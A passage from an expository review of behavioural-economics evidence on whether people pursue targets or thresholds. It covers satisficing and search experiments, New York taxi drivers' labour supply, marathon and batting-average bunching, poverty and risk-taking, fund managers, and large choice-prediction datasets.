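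The payment rule in the main experiment gives another reason to doubt that the students were optimizing. Later selections were less likely to count, so an optimizing student would have lowered their threshold over time, but Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did this. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people satisfice as a rule of thumb, perhaps one they bring from everyday choices, where looking at more options also teaches them what is available. In *Adaptive stochastic search*, Aguiar and Kimya (2019) later extended the theory to thresholds that depend on the set of options.

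Whatever its origin, this threshold is little evidence of what the students wanted. The value of each option was certain, and presumably all of them would have preferred 20 dollars to 12. They stopped at 12 because looking further was tedious. A system that treated the threshold as a target would conclude that they were indifferent between the two sums, but a helpful assistant would do the arithmetic and pick the option worth the most.

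Records of search can also count against satisficing. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, notes that a satisficer who hasn't looked at everything should choose the last option they looked at, and should be more likely to stop after finding a good one. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, found that online shoppers went back to sellers they had already seen, and that the prices they found did not affect whether they kept looking. Their behaviour was closer to deciding in advance how many sellers to check and then buying from the best. However, the model that failed assumes that shoppers know the range of prices beforehand, as the New York students did. A shopper still learning about prices might return to an earlier seller for that reason.

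People may also mix optimal search with satisficing. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked participants' eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found that participants were good at picking the best of the items they had seen. The participants' rule for when to stop searching combined features of both.

### Asking people for their thresholds

Researchers can also find a threshold by asking people to state it. The economist Werner Güth and his colleagues have run several experiments in which people state the profits they aspire to and then must choose actions that achieve them. In one, *Satisficing in sales competition* (Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues, 2009), 128 students acted as firms, each competing with one other firm. If demand is $D$, a firm that sells $x$ units while its competitor sells $y$ earns $(D - x - y)\,x$. Demand could be 12, 24 or 48, and for each level the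 students chose a quantity, predicted their competitor's quantity and stated the profit that would satisfy them.

Suppose a student facing a demand of 24 expects the competitor to sell 8 units and plans to sell 5. The expected profit is 55, which is below the student's aspiration of 60. The student can plan to sell 6 units instead (for an expected profit of 60), predict lower sales for the competitor, or lower the aspiration to 55.

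For the first 12 rounds, the software made students revise their answers until every aspiration was achievable. About 77% of the 4,608 aspirations were achievable straight away. When one was not, students changed it about two-thirds of the time, and changed their own quantity only about 17% of the time. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest this is because lowering an aspiration takes no calculation, while finding a better quantity means thinking again about the market.

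In the last 12 rounds, students could keep a plan that fell short of their three aspirations. More than 60% still finished each round with a plan that met all of them, and 37% of the students did so in every round. Berninghaus and colleagues take this as support for satisficing. However, when the software told students that an aspiration was out of reach, they revised something in only 150 of 1,368 cases (about 11%). Most of the plans that met the aspirations therefore came from students whose first answers were already consistent, and few of the other students cared enough about the mismatch to correct it.

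The students were also not maximizing. Only about 3% of their plans combined the most profitable quantities, given their predictions, with the highest achievable aspirations. Among students whose plans met their aspirations, 70% aimed below their own expected profit at all three levels of demand. The payment rule partly explains this. Half the time, students were paid the amount they had aspired to, but only if their actual profit reached it, so a cautious student would aim lower for that reason alone. But in a later experiment with three competing firms, where such caution mattered less, about 77% of participants still set at least one aspiration lower than they needed to.

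Simon expected aspirations to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find, so these revisions are consistent with his theory. But they make stated targets less useful for predicting choices, because when a person lowers an unreachable target, the target results from the choice rather than determining it.

### Where people look when they gamble

Eye tracking gives a more detailed record because it shows which numbers a person reads before deciding. Venkatraman and colleagues studied the shortcut of choosing the option most likely to win, and found that where people looked before deciding predicted their choices on individual problems. People also gathered information differently in different contexts, which the researchers interpret as evidence that people switch between strategies.

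Two members of that team took part in a follow-up with a closely related task. Kwak, Payne and colleagues, in *The Rational Adolescent*, started with a gamble that had a large gain, a large loss and something between them that was zero or a small loss, all equally likely. They made three gambles from it by adding the same number of points to a different outcome each time. For example, adding 20 points to a gamble on 45, −5 or −45 gives:

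| Outcome improved | Possible results (points) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 65, −5, −45 | 1 in 3 |
| Middle | 45, 15, −45 | 2 in 3 |
| Worst | 45, −5, −25 | 1 in 3 |

All three gambles average 5 points. As in Payne's 2005 experiment, concave utility and the usual version of prospect theory both favour improving the worst outcome. But in the data Kwak and colleagues analysed, both the 33 young adults and the 20 adolescents most often chose the gamble with the best chance of winning, followed by the one that reduced the worst loss.

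The fewer numbers people looked at, the more often they tended to choose the gamble most likely to win. The adults concentrated on that gamble from early in a trial, while the adolescents looked at more of the numbers, spread their attention more evenly and more often chose to reduce the worst loss. Kwak and colleagues conclude that the adults used a shortcut while the adolescents weighed the outcomes.

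The gaze data fit the use of a shortcut, but they also fit a real preference for winning. Someone who only cares about finishing above zero has no reason to study the size of each gain and loss, so they too will look at fewer numbers. The change in people's behaviour with context is better evidence for a shortcut, for the same reason that Ert and Erev's switch from shekels to agoras is.

The layout may also have encouraged people to look at the chance of winning. The middle outcome, which decided whether a gamble usually won, was always in the middle column. Reutskaja and colleagues found that people look more often at certain parts of a display and that this biases their choices. The stakes were also small, with a bonus of at most 5 dollars, and participants did not know how many points were worth a dollar until the experiment ended.

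Gaze is linked to risk taking in simpler gambles too. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018) reports that loss aversion in people's choices was related to how they divided their attention between losses and gains. In *The formation of preference in risky choice*, people who looked more at amounts than at probabilities tended to choose riskier gambles, with a correlation of 0.48. These correlations don't show whether attention changes what people choose or whether people look at what already matters to them.

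Other results suggest that gaze provides only limited evidence about strategy. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* found that people's patterns of looking were much the same whatever the amounts and probabilities, although they looked for longer when the probabilities were similar. People usually chose the gamble they had looked at most, and this link was partly independent of the effect of the amounts and probabilities. Researchers are still comparing basic accounts of how people choose. Yang, Emeric and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes as they chose between lotteries of varying complexity, to test whether people evaluate one lottery at a time or compare lotteries one feature at a time.

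Gaze may therefore be most useful when combined with choices. *Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement* (Yang, Toubia and De Jong, 2015) fits a single model to both, treating the information that consumers look up as part of the decision. A similar model could help to detect a target, but it would need gambles that give a person aiming for the target and a person weighing every outcome reason to look at different numbers.

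## Behaviour outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments so far, people chose between options that a researcher had designed, usually for small sums. A taxi driver deciding when to go home has a day's income at stake, and any target is the driver's own. Field data can therefore show whether people pursue targets that nobody has suggested to them. But as with Zeisberger's example of trading records, researchers don't know what odds people have in mind, so a driver who stops early may have reached a target or may expect a slow evening.

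Much of the field evidence also concerns effort rather than risk. A driver who goes home on reaching 200 dollars seems to value the next dollar less than the last one, but has not chosen between a safe option and a risky one. Under expected utility theory, a kink in the driver's utility function at 200 dollars could explain the decision to stop, and would also make the driver cautious about gambles around that sum. Few studies have checked whether people who stop at a target are also cautious about gambles around it.

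### The wage test

In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler proposed that New York taxi drivers work until they reach a daily income target. Many of these drivers lease a cab for a 12-hour shift, pay a fixed fee and keep the fares, so they can stop whenever they like.

The test uses the wage elasticity of hours, which is the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1%. A driver with a strict target of 200 dollars works 10 hours when fares bring in 20 dollars an hour and 8 hours when they bring in 25, which is an elasticity of −1. Standard theory predicts a positive elasticity for temporary changes in earnings, because one good day hardly affects a driver's lifetime wealth and the driver should work longer when the work pays better. Working to a target also lowers a driver's average hourly earnings. Over one day of each kind, the driver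 with the target makes 400 dollars in 18 hours, while a driver who works 8 hours on the slow day and 10 on the busy one makes 410 dollars in the same time.

Camerer and colleagues used three sets of trip sheets, the paper forms on which drivers wrote down their fares. The largest covered 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers, as the economist Henry Farber notes in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014). The simplest estimates of the elasticity ranged from −0.62 to −0.19.

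### How errors in hours imitate a target

Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by the hours worked, so any error in the hours causes an opposite error in hourly earnings. Economists call the resulting distortion division bias. Suppose a driver earns 200 dollars in 8 hours every day, but a researcher misreads one sheet as 10 hours. The data then contain one day of 10 hours at 20 dollars an hour and another of 8 hours at 25. The estimated elasticity of hours with respect to hourly earnings is −1, although the driver worked the same hours for the same pay on both days.

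Camerer and colleagues knew of the problem and tried to avoid it by predicting each driver's hourly earnings from what other drivers earned on the same day, which a mistake on that driver's sheet does not affect. With this correction, the estimates for the two larger sets became more negative, between −1.31 and −0.93.

The correction does not account for factors that affect all drivers at once, an objection that Farber raised and Thakral and Tô (2021) repeat in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*. For example, many drivers may want to be at home on a holiday evening. Cabs become scarce, so the remaining drivers find passengers faster. Hours are short and hourly earnings are high that day, even if no driver has an income target.

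Electronic meters later provided much better data. Farber analysed about 5 million shifts by 8,802 New York drivers between 2009 and 2013. He estimated an uncorrected elasticity of −0.10 after allowing for differences between drivers and for predictable changes in earnings. The estimate rose to 0.59 when he used other drivers' earnings to correct for division bias.

Farber also worked out when a target should matter. In his model, a dollar is worth more below the target than above it, so the utility function has a kink. If hourly earnings are very low, the driver gives up before reaching the target, and if they are very high, the driver carries on past it. In between, the driver stops exactly at the target. The highest hourly earnings in this middle range, divided by the lowest, equal

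$$\lambda^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of losses relative to gains and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity the driver would have without a target. If $\lambda$ is 1.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the target is the income the driver expected, the range runs from about 6% below expected hourly earnings to about 8% above. On nine days in ten, citywide earnings were within about 7% of what Farber's model predicted for that day. Drivers with even moderate loss aversion should therefore have looked like target earners most of the time. Yet on the half of days when earnings were closest to expectations, the elasticity was still 0.38, compared with 0.58 on the other days. Farber takes the lower figure as a weak sign that targets have some influence.

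His title refers to a popular application of the theory. If rain increases demand, drivers with targets should reach them sooner and go home, leaving fewer cabs on the street. Farber found about 7% fewer cabs when it rained. Drivers spent more time with passengers but drove more slowly, so they earned no more per hour and could not have been reaching their targets early. He suggests that they stop because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

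Experience also seems to matter. New drivers with low elasticities were more likely to quit, and the elasticities of those who stayed rose over time. If a driver abandons a daily target after some practice, the target was probably a mistake or a beginner's rule of thumb, and a poor guide to what the driver wants. Individual drivers also differ from the average. According to Thakral and Tô, about a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers in Farber's data had negative elasticities.

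### Targets based on expectations

A more direct test looks at whether drivers go home or look for another passenger after each trip. A driver with an income target should be more likely to go home as the day's income rises, even when the hours worked are the same. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, Farber ran this test on trip sheets from 21 drivers and found that hours mattered much more than income. But the sample was small, and by Thakral and Tô's calculation, his results were compatible with anything from a 2% fall to a 4% rise in the chance of stopping when income was 10% higher.

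In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, Farber then allowed each driver to have a hidden target that varied from day to day. He found that drivers might have such a target, but it varied a lot and most shifts ended before the driver reached it, so it is not much use for predicting when a driver will stop.

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin had meanwhile proposed that people's reference points are their recent expectations. In their model, a driver who expects a busy Friday starts the day with a higher target and works long hours, as standard theory also predicts. The driver behaves like a target earner only when earnings are unexpectedly high or low. This limits how much a target can explain, since Farber estimates that only about an eighth of the variation in hourly earnings is unexpected.

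Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, applied this theory to Farber's 21 drivers. They gave each driver a target for hours as well as income, each set at the driver's average on previous shifts on the same day of the week. Suppose a driver expects to earn 200 dollars in 8 hours. At 30 dollars an hour, the driver reaches the income target first, after 6 hours and 40 minutes. At 20 dollars an hour, the driver reaches the hours target first and needs another two hours to reach the income target.

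Crawford and Meng found that the target reached second seemed to matter more. When the first hour had gone better than expected, hours had a clear effect on stopping and income did not. When it had gone worse, the opposite was true. This reversal would be hard to explain without targets, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the effect of hours. The estimated effect of an extra hour on the probability of stopping was 2.8 percentage points after a good start and 0.5 after a bad one. The estimated effect of an extra 100 dollars was almost the same in both cases, at 3.5 and 3.7 points, and was statistically significant only after a bad start because that estimate was more precise.

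### Targets that adapt during a shift

Thakral and Tô had far more data, covering 5.8 million shifts by over 37,000 drivers in 2013. They compared drivers who had worked for the same length of time and finished a trip in the same neighbourhood. For a driver who had worked eight and a half hours, 10% more income (about $26) raised the chance of stopping by about 3%, from 13.2% to 13.6%.

An extra $26 earned in the eighth hour raised a driver's chance of stopping by about 10%, to 14.6%, but the same amount earned in the first four hours had little or no effect. The timing would not matter to a driver who was comparing the day's total with a fixed target.

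Thakral and Tô conclude that drivers' reference points adapt to surprises during the shift. They estimate that the reference point adjusts for about 40% of a surprise within an hour and about 90% within four hours. An unexpected extra 50 dollars would therefore raise it by about 20 dollars within an hour and about 45 dollars within four, by which time the driver regards most of the gain as normal. A target that an analyst infers at noon may thus be out of date by the evening. In DellaVigna and LiCalzi's model, the target follows the average of past payoffs, so it also adapts, but over a longer period.

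Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reference Dependence* that drivers could behave this way without any target. They point out that well-paid trips often end in outer parts of the city, where passengers are scarce. A trip that ends in Queens, for instance, pays about 11 dollars an hour more than one within Manhattan, but the driver can then expect to earn about 10 dollars an hour less until the end of the next trip, so it makes sense to go home.

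To test this, they separated income by the prospects of the neighbourhoods where drivers earned it. Eighth-hour income from areas with poor prospects strongly raised the chance of stopping, while such income from areas with good prospects lowered it. An income target would not produce that difference. Some sign of a recency effect remained, though, since seventh-hour income from areas with good prospects still made drivers more likely to stop.

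The two sides also disagree about whether high recent earnings predict high earnings in the hours that follow. Thakral and Tô found that drivers who had earned more in recent hours could expect to earn more if they continued, which makes stopping harder to explain without a target. Buchholz and colleagues found that after unusually high earnings, drivers could expect to earn less. Both could be right, because a driver who has just had a busy hour of short trips in Manhattan is probably closer to new passengers than one who has just made a long trip to Queens.

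Buchholz and colleagues also have a new explanation for the original negative elasticities. Drivers seem to take more breaks as a shift goes on, which lowers average hourly earnings on long shifts. Using other drivers' earnings does not correct for this. Buchholz and colleagues applied both Camerer and colleagues' method and Farber's to data from 2012, removing more of the likely break time at each step.

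| How they counted working hours | Elasticity, Camerer's method | Elasticity, Farber's method |
|---|---|---|
| Whole shift | −0.68 | 0.52 |
| Without waits beyond 30 minutes | −0.37 | 0.97 |
| Without waits beyond 10 minutes | 0.05 | 1.51 |
| Trips plus typical waiting time | 0.42 | 1.87 |

The elasticity can therefore change sign depending on the definition of an hour's work. It also changes sign between the two methods in the first row, mainly because Farber's method accounts for more of the predictable differences between days, weeks and drivers.

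The dispute continues. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* examines how drivers in Singapore respond to unexpected changes in income from lost bookings, and finds that they behave as if they had income targets. Because a lost booking is mostly bad luck, this approach avoids some of the problems of comparing good days with bad ones.

### Changing people's pay at random

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding at random who earns more. In 2007, Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette reported an experiment in which 42 Swiss bicycle messengers received a 25% higher commission for two weeks. The messengers worked longer but put in less effort per hour. The researchers had also offered them lotteries to measure their loss aversion, and the effect of the higher commission on revenue depended on how loss averse a messenger was. This is one of the few field results that connect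 effort to risk in the same people, though 42 is a small sample for comparing messengers who differ in loss aversion.

Two recent experiments found little sign of a fixed daily target. *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers* (Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam, 2026) reports the first, which involved 109 magazine sellers in Stockholm, most of them homeless. A coin toss decided whether each seller received a bonus for the October issue or had to wait until November. Sellers normally kept 40 kronor per copy, and the bonus added 10 kronor for each copy sold by mobile payment. Those with the bonus sold more copies.

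Ekman and colleagues applied a method similar to that of the taxi studies to the sellers' earlier sales. It gave a large negative elasticity, which would have suggested that the sellers were target earners. Much of this came from division bias, and the estimate moved towards zero when they used the weather to correct for it. Sellers also worked more the day after a good day. One weakness of the experiment is that sellers who knew their bonus would come in November had a reason to work less in October. The bonus may also have let some sellers buy more copies to sell than they could otherwise afford.

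In the second experiment, Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply*, studied vendors at an open-air market in India who earned about 10 rupees an hour. They paid some vendors an extra 10, 30 or 60 rupees an hour for two days. The vendors did not respond on the first day, but on the second they worked about 10 minutes longer for each extra 10 rupees an hour.

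Andersen and colleagues also arranged for a foreign customer to pay some betel-nut sellers 500 rupees for a pack that normally cost 17. This was about a week's earnings, so a seller with a fixed daily target could have gone home at once. These sellers were no more likely to leave than the others, and they haggled just as hard with later customers. The researchers suggest that the sellers' reference points had time to adjust because the money came in the morning. The sellers may also not have counted the windfall towards their daily target.

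Some workers do have daily income targets, but for practical reasons. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson asked 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya how much cash they needed each day, and found that many treated that amount as the day's target. They suggest that aiming to earn enough for the day helps people keep going in such a tiring job. If so, the target is a way to manage effort, and drivers may value money earned beyond it no less.

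### Bunching at round numbers

Marathon runners often aim for a round number, such as finishing in under four hours. In 2017, Eric Allen, Patricia Dechow, Devin Pope and George Wu published a study of almost 9.8 million finishing times showing that runners bunch at such numbers. To measure bunching, researchers count the finishers in each minute and draw a smooth curve through the counts on either side of the round number. The curve estimates how many people would have finished in each minute if the number had no special meaning. If the curve predicts 1,000 finishers in the last minute before four hours and 1,300 people finish then, the excess is 300 runners.

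Jumps and kinks in the value of a finishing time both produce an excess of finishers at the round number, but they have different effects just after it. Suppose that speeding up by $k$ minutes takes each runner $k^2$ units of effort, and that finishing within four hours is worth 9 of those units. Runners who would have finished up to three minutes late speed up, because doing so takes at most 9 units, and slower runners do not. Finishers therefore pile up at four hours, leaving a gap over the next three minutes.

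Now suppose there is no bonus, but each minute saved is worth an extra 2 units while the runner is behind the four-hour mark. A runner who saves $k$ minutes gains $2k - k^2$, which is greatest when $k$ is 1. Everyone who would have been more than a minute late therefore runs one minute faster, and those who would have been less than a minute late finish in exactly four hours. Finishers again cluster at four hours, but there is no gap just after it because slower runners move up to fill the space.

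Real runners cannot control their times that precisely, so a jump would produce a dip in the counts instead of an empty gap. In the marathon data, the number of finishers is high just before four hours and drops sharply just after, which looks more like the effect of a jump than of a kink alone. This pattern also fits the survey of runners' satisfaction, which found both a jump at the goal and loss aversion around it.

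Allen and colleagues found that the bunching came partly from planning and partly from extra effort near the finish. They concluded that pacesetters and rewards such as qualifying for the Boston Marathon could not explain it. This makes the marathon better evidence of self-chosen targets than the experiments that pay people for reaching a threshold, though it is still evidence about effort. A runner who starts too fast hoping to beat four hours is taking a risk, but we can't tell from a finishing time what odds the runner thought they were accepting.

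Devin Pope and Uri Simonsohn's *Round Numbers as Goals* (2011) bears more directly on risk. They studied professional baseball players, whose batting average is hits divided by official attempts. Players like to end the season with an average of at least .300. A player with 150 hits in 500 attempts has an average of .300. One more failure would lower it to .299, so the safest way to protect it is to stop batting. A player with 150 hits in 501 attempts has .299 and can reach .301 with a hit. If he fails, his average still rounds to .299, so he has almost nothing to lose by trying.

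Pope and Simonsohn found that baseball players finished the season with a batting average just above .300 more often than just below it. Players just below .300 were less likely to accept a walk, which lets a batter reach first base without counting as an attempt. Those who had just reached .300 were more likely to have a substitute take their place. Players gambled when they were just short of the goal and avoided gambling once they had reached it. However, a player's manager has a say in who bats, and a .300 average may help in contract negotiations.

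The same study found that high-school students were more likely to retake the SAT, an American university admissions test, if their score was just below a round number. A retake is also a gamble, but students who can submit their better score risk little besides time and the fee. Some may have believed that universities treat round numbers as cut-offs, in which case the difference would reflect beliefs about admissions rather than their own goals.

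### Poverty and desperation

Poverty is a more serious test, because missing a target can mean losing a home. Researchers have long disagreed about whether poor people take fewer risks, because they cannot afford a loss, or more, because they have little left to lose. The desperation-threshold model, which Benoît de Courson and Daniel Nettle proposed in 2021 to help explain crime in deprived places, predicts both behaviours. It assumes that people try above all to keep enough resources for their basic needs, much as a foraging bird tries to get enough food for the night.

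Suppose basic needs cost 1,000 pounds a month, and a person can bet 200 pounds on a coin toss. Someone with 1,100 pounds should refuse, because a loss would leave them short. Someone with 900 pounds should accept, because winning is the only way to cover their needs. Someone with only 500 pounds would fall short even if they won, so they would need a larger and usually more dangerous gamble. Someone with 2,000 pounds can meet their needs whether they win or lose. A plot of people's willingness to take risks against their resources should therefore be roughly V-shaped, with the most cautious people just above the 1,000-pound threshold.

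De Courson, Willem Frankenhuis and Nettle tested the model with survey data from 472 adults in the UK and France. Their 2025 paper, *Poverty Is Associated with Both Risk Avoidance and Risk Taking*, reports support for the V shape. Unlike the taxi and marathon studies, this is evidence about risk itself, and it counts against a utility function that is concave everywhere. A smooth S-shaped curve that is steepest around the cost of basic needs predicts much the same pattern, so the result does not require a jump in utility.

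A survey also cannot show whether the poverty or the risk-taking came first. People who take big risks sometimes lose their money, which would put risk-takers among the poorest even if poverty had no effect on their preferences. People in difficulty may also judge the odds differently, or have only risky options to choose from.

### Fund managers late in the year

Investment funds leave better records of the risks they take. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison's *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1997) starts from investors' tendency to move their money into funds that have done well over the calendar year. Fund companies usually earn a percentage of the money they manage, so attracting more of it raises their income. Like the foraging bird, a fund that is a little behind in September may gain by taking more risk, while one that is ahead may take less to protect its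 lead. An investor who only wants a good return for a given level of risk has no reason to want these changes.

Chevalier and Ellison estimated how new investment responded to the performance of growth funds and growth-and-income funds between 1982 and 1992. They then compared the funds' shareholdings in September and December of the same year. The funds changed their risk in line with the incentives that this investment response created. Holdings show what a manager chose, whereas variation in a fund's returns also depends on luck.

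Results based on returns have been less reliable. Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks reported in 1996 that funds behind at mid-year increased their volatility more than funds that were ahead. In 2001, Jeffrey Busse repeated the analysis with daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. He traced the earlier result to a bias in estimating volatility from monthly data.

The direction of the effect may also depend on managers' incentives. In 2009, Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found that managers who were behind took more risk when their main concern was pay, but less when they were in greater danger of losing their jobs, such as after a fall in the market. An observer therefore can't infer a manager's target from ranking alone, because a manager who is behind may be trying to reach the top of the table or just to stay employed.

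## Large choice datasets and rival explanations

Most of the experiments described so far compare two or three theories on a few gambles, which researchers chose because the theories make different predictions about them. A theory can pass such a test and still predict other choices badly. Researchers have also collected choices between hundreds or thousands of gambles, many of them generated at random, and compared how well dozens of models predict them. If people often care about reaching a target, models that include one should predict these choices better.

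### BEAST and the sign of a payoff

Erev, Ert and colleagues (2016), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, tried to find a single model that explains 14 known departures from maximizing expected value. They used 30 problems that demonstrate these departures and 60 that an algorithm drew at random. Israeli students made 25 choices in each problem they faced, the first five without seeing any results. One randomly drawn choice determined each student's pay.

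Two of the 14 effects look like the result of a target at zero. In the break-even effect, people take more risk when only the gamble can avoid a loss. Faced with a sure loss of 1 shekel or an even chance of losing 2 or nothing, students gambled 58% of the time, compared with 48% when every outcome was 1 shekel worse and a loss was unavoidable. In the get-something effect, people take less risk when only the safe option guarantees a gain. Offered a sure 1 shekel or an even chance of 2 or nothing, students gambled 35% of the time, compared with 41% when every outcome was 1 shekel better and both options guaranteed a gain. These differences are small, and prospect theory also predicts their direction because its value curve bends most sharply near zero.

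The model that Erev and colleagues built is called BEAST, short for Best Estimate And Sampling Tools. It scores each option by adding its expected value to the average of one to three imagined outcomes, plus some random error. The simulated chooser has four ways of imagining an outcome. One uses the true odds, one treats all outcomes as equally likely, one usually assumes the worst, and one considers only whether the outcome is a gain or a loss. This last method, the sign tool, replaces every gain with $R$ and every loss with $-R$, where $R$ is the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the problem. Over many draws, its average is

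$$R\,[P(\text{gain}) - P(\text{loss})].$$

The sign tool's scoring has the same form as the success and failure terms in Diecidue and van de Ven's model, with a target of zero, but $R$ grows with the stakes, while their bonus and penalty are fixed. In the first break-even problem, $R$ is 2, so the sure loss scores −2 and the gamble scores −1 on average. When every outcome is 1 shekel worse, both options score −2, so the tool no longer favours the gamble. With the fitted parameters, simulated choosers use the sign tool for about one imagined outcome in six before they see any results, and less often afterwards.

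Erev and colleagues then invited other researchers to predict choices in 60 new problems. Twenty-five teams submitted models, and the top 12 models were all variants of BEAST. The runner-up used the sign tool twice as often as the other two biased tools, but it also changed other parts of BEAST.

To see which parts of BEAST mattered, Erev and colleagues gave its ingredients to a standard machine-learning algorithm and removed them in turn. Removing the information about signs increased the prediction error by about 11%, compared with 72% for expected values and 59% for the chance that one option pays more than the other. The sign of a payoff therefore adds fairly little once a model has the other ingredients, although those ingredients may partly make up for its absence.

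An option's chance of paying more than the other option is also a probability of success, with the other option's payoff as the target. Erev and colleagues interpret a preference for the option more likely to pay more as a wish to avoid regret. In one problem, students chose between 6 shekels if an event happened and 9 shekels if it did not, with both equally likely. Once they could see the results, they chose the better option 85% of the time. When the better option paid only 8 shekels, but paid if the same event happened as for the 6, they chose it 97% of the time. A utility function of the student's own payoff cannot explain why students chose the smaller prize more often. The result fits a target that depends on what the other option would have paid.

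### Ten thousand choice problems

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. For each theory they tested, they fitted a neural network that could learn any function the theory allows. The network for expected utility theory, for example, could learn a utility curve of almost any shape, but had to weight the utilities by their probabilities.

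| Model | What it could learn | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | One utility function and one probability-weighting function | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, combined differently for each problem | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Any pattern in the two gambles | 84.8% |

Peterson and colleagues prefer the mixture of theories, which predicts new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and is easier to interpret. One of the mixture's utility functions is symmetric and the other shows loss aversion. The mixture has no explicit term for the chance of success. The expected utility network could have learned a utility curve that rises very steeply at zero if that had improved its predictions, but the curve Peterson and colleagues describe flattens as amounts grow and treats gains and losses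 differently, much like the curves in earlier theories.

This is evidence against a large jump at zero that most people share, but people could have other targets that the data don't reveal. The networks learned to predict the share of people who chose each gamble, and averaging over people with different targets smooths out their jumps. The participants also had no bill to pay out of their winnings, so they lacked that reason to have a target.

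Predictions improved markedly when the utility of an outcome could depend on the outcomes of the other gamble. LiCalzi's account of the Allais paradox predicts this dependence, since the available options help set the target. But regret theory predicts it too, so the improvement is evidence against a fixed utility function but doesn't show that a moving target should replace it.

*The Wisdom of Model Crowds* (He, Analytis and Bhatia, 2021) compared target-based models with their rivals more directly. The study fitted 58 models to 76,910 choices by 825 people, taken from 19 earlier datasets. Its threshold models included Fishburn's measure of below-target risk and Diecidue and van de Ven's model. A version of prospect theory predicted individuals' choices best, both for gambles with only gains and for those that mixed gains and losses. However, combining the predictions of many models worked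 better than any single model, and He and colleagues conclude that different models capture different aspects of how people choose.

Small differences in predictive accuracy may not show which choice model is better. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) found that models of choices between described gambles matched people's choices more closely than the same people's earlier choices did. The models also poorly predicted those people's choices in another session.

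Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, is a large language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. It predicts what a participant will do from a written description of the experiment. Centaur has no separate term for the chance of success that researchers could remove, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether people use one. Researchers could have it predict choices on the same gambles with and without rent to pay, but they would need to check those predictions against the choices of real people.

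### Small bets and concave utility

Expected utility theory has a separate problem with small bets. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that a concave utility function over total wealth implies absurd choices if it is used to explain caution about small sums. In Ert and Erev's example, a person who turns down an even chance of winning 11 dollars or losing 10 would also turn down an even chance of winning a billion dollars or losing 100.

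The proof assumes that the person would refuse the small bet at any level of wealth. Refusing it means that the next 11 dollars add no more utility than the last 10, so on average each is worth at most 10/11 as much. Repeating this argument at other levels of wealth shows that the value of a dollar falls by at least one eleventh for every 11 dollars gained, and rises by at least a tenth for every 11 lost. Suppose the next 11 dollars are worth one unit each on average. The total value of all possible gains is then at most

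$$11\left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots\right) = 121$$

units, while losing 100 dollars costs at least 166. No prize can make up for that loss.

The theorem does not show what should replace concave utility. Rabin favoured loss aversion. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, losing 10 dollars matters as much as gaining 22.50, so the person refuses the small bet but accepts the one for a billion. A target of not losing money also explains both choices. A person who otherwise values each dollar equally will refuse the small bet if avoiding a loss is worth more than 1 dollar to them, and will still accept the large one.

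People are also less cautious about very small bets than the example suggests. In Erev and colleagues' experiment, students accepted an even chance of winning or losing 50 shekels only 34% of the time, but accepted the same bet for 1 shekel 49% of the time.

### Noisy perception of amounts

People may also avoid risk because they perceive amounts imprecisely. In 2021, the economists Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed that we perceive sums of money much as we judge the number of dots in a picture, with larger errors for larger numbers. Adjusting each estimate towards the amounts we usually see is a sensible way to allow for these errors, and it makes large sums seem smaller than they are and small sums seem larger.

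In their model, a person's typical estimate of a sum is proportional to that sum raised to a power $\beta$, which is 1 when perception is exact and lower when it is noisy. A person offered $X$ dollars with probability $p$ is therefore typically indifferent to a sure amount $C$ when

$$p\,X^\beta = C^\beta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = X\,p^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.68, a 50% chance of winning 100 dollars has a certainty equivalent of about 36 dollars, the median that Tversky and Kahneman found. A utility function with an exponent of 0.68 gives the same result, but in the model with $\beta$, the person values every dollar equally and only misjudges the amounts.

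The model can explain why people are cautious about gambles for small gains, because the certainty equivalent is the same fraction of the prize whether the prize is 10 dollars or 10,000. It also explains why people choose differently when they face the same gamble again. But in its simplest form it treats gains and losses alike, so it predicts that people will usually accept the bet to win 11 dollars or lose 10. It also doesn't explain why it would matter whether an outcome is just above or just below zero, as it seemed to in Zeisberger's experiments.

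### Removing the risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the patterns that prospect theory describes would remain without risk. Participants valued lotteries of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. Each lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random. Participants also valued a "deterministic mirror" of each lottery, which had the same boxes but paid their average with certainty, $22.50 in this example. Someone who understood the mirror and calculated the average would value it at exactly that amount.

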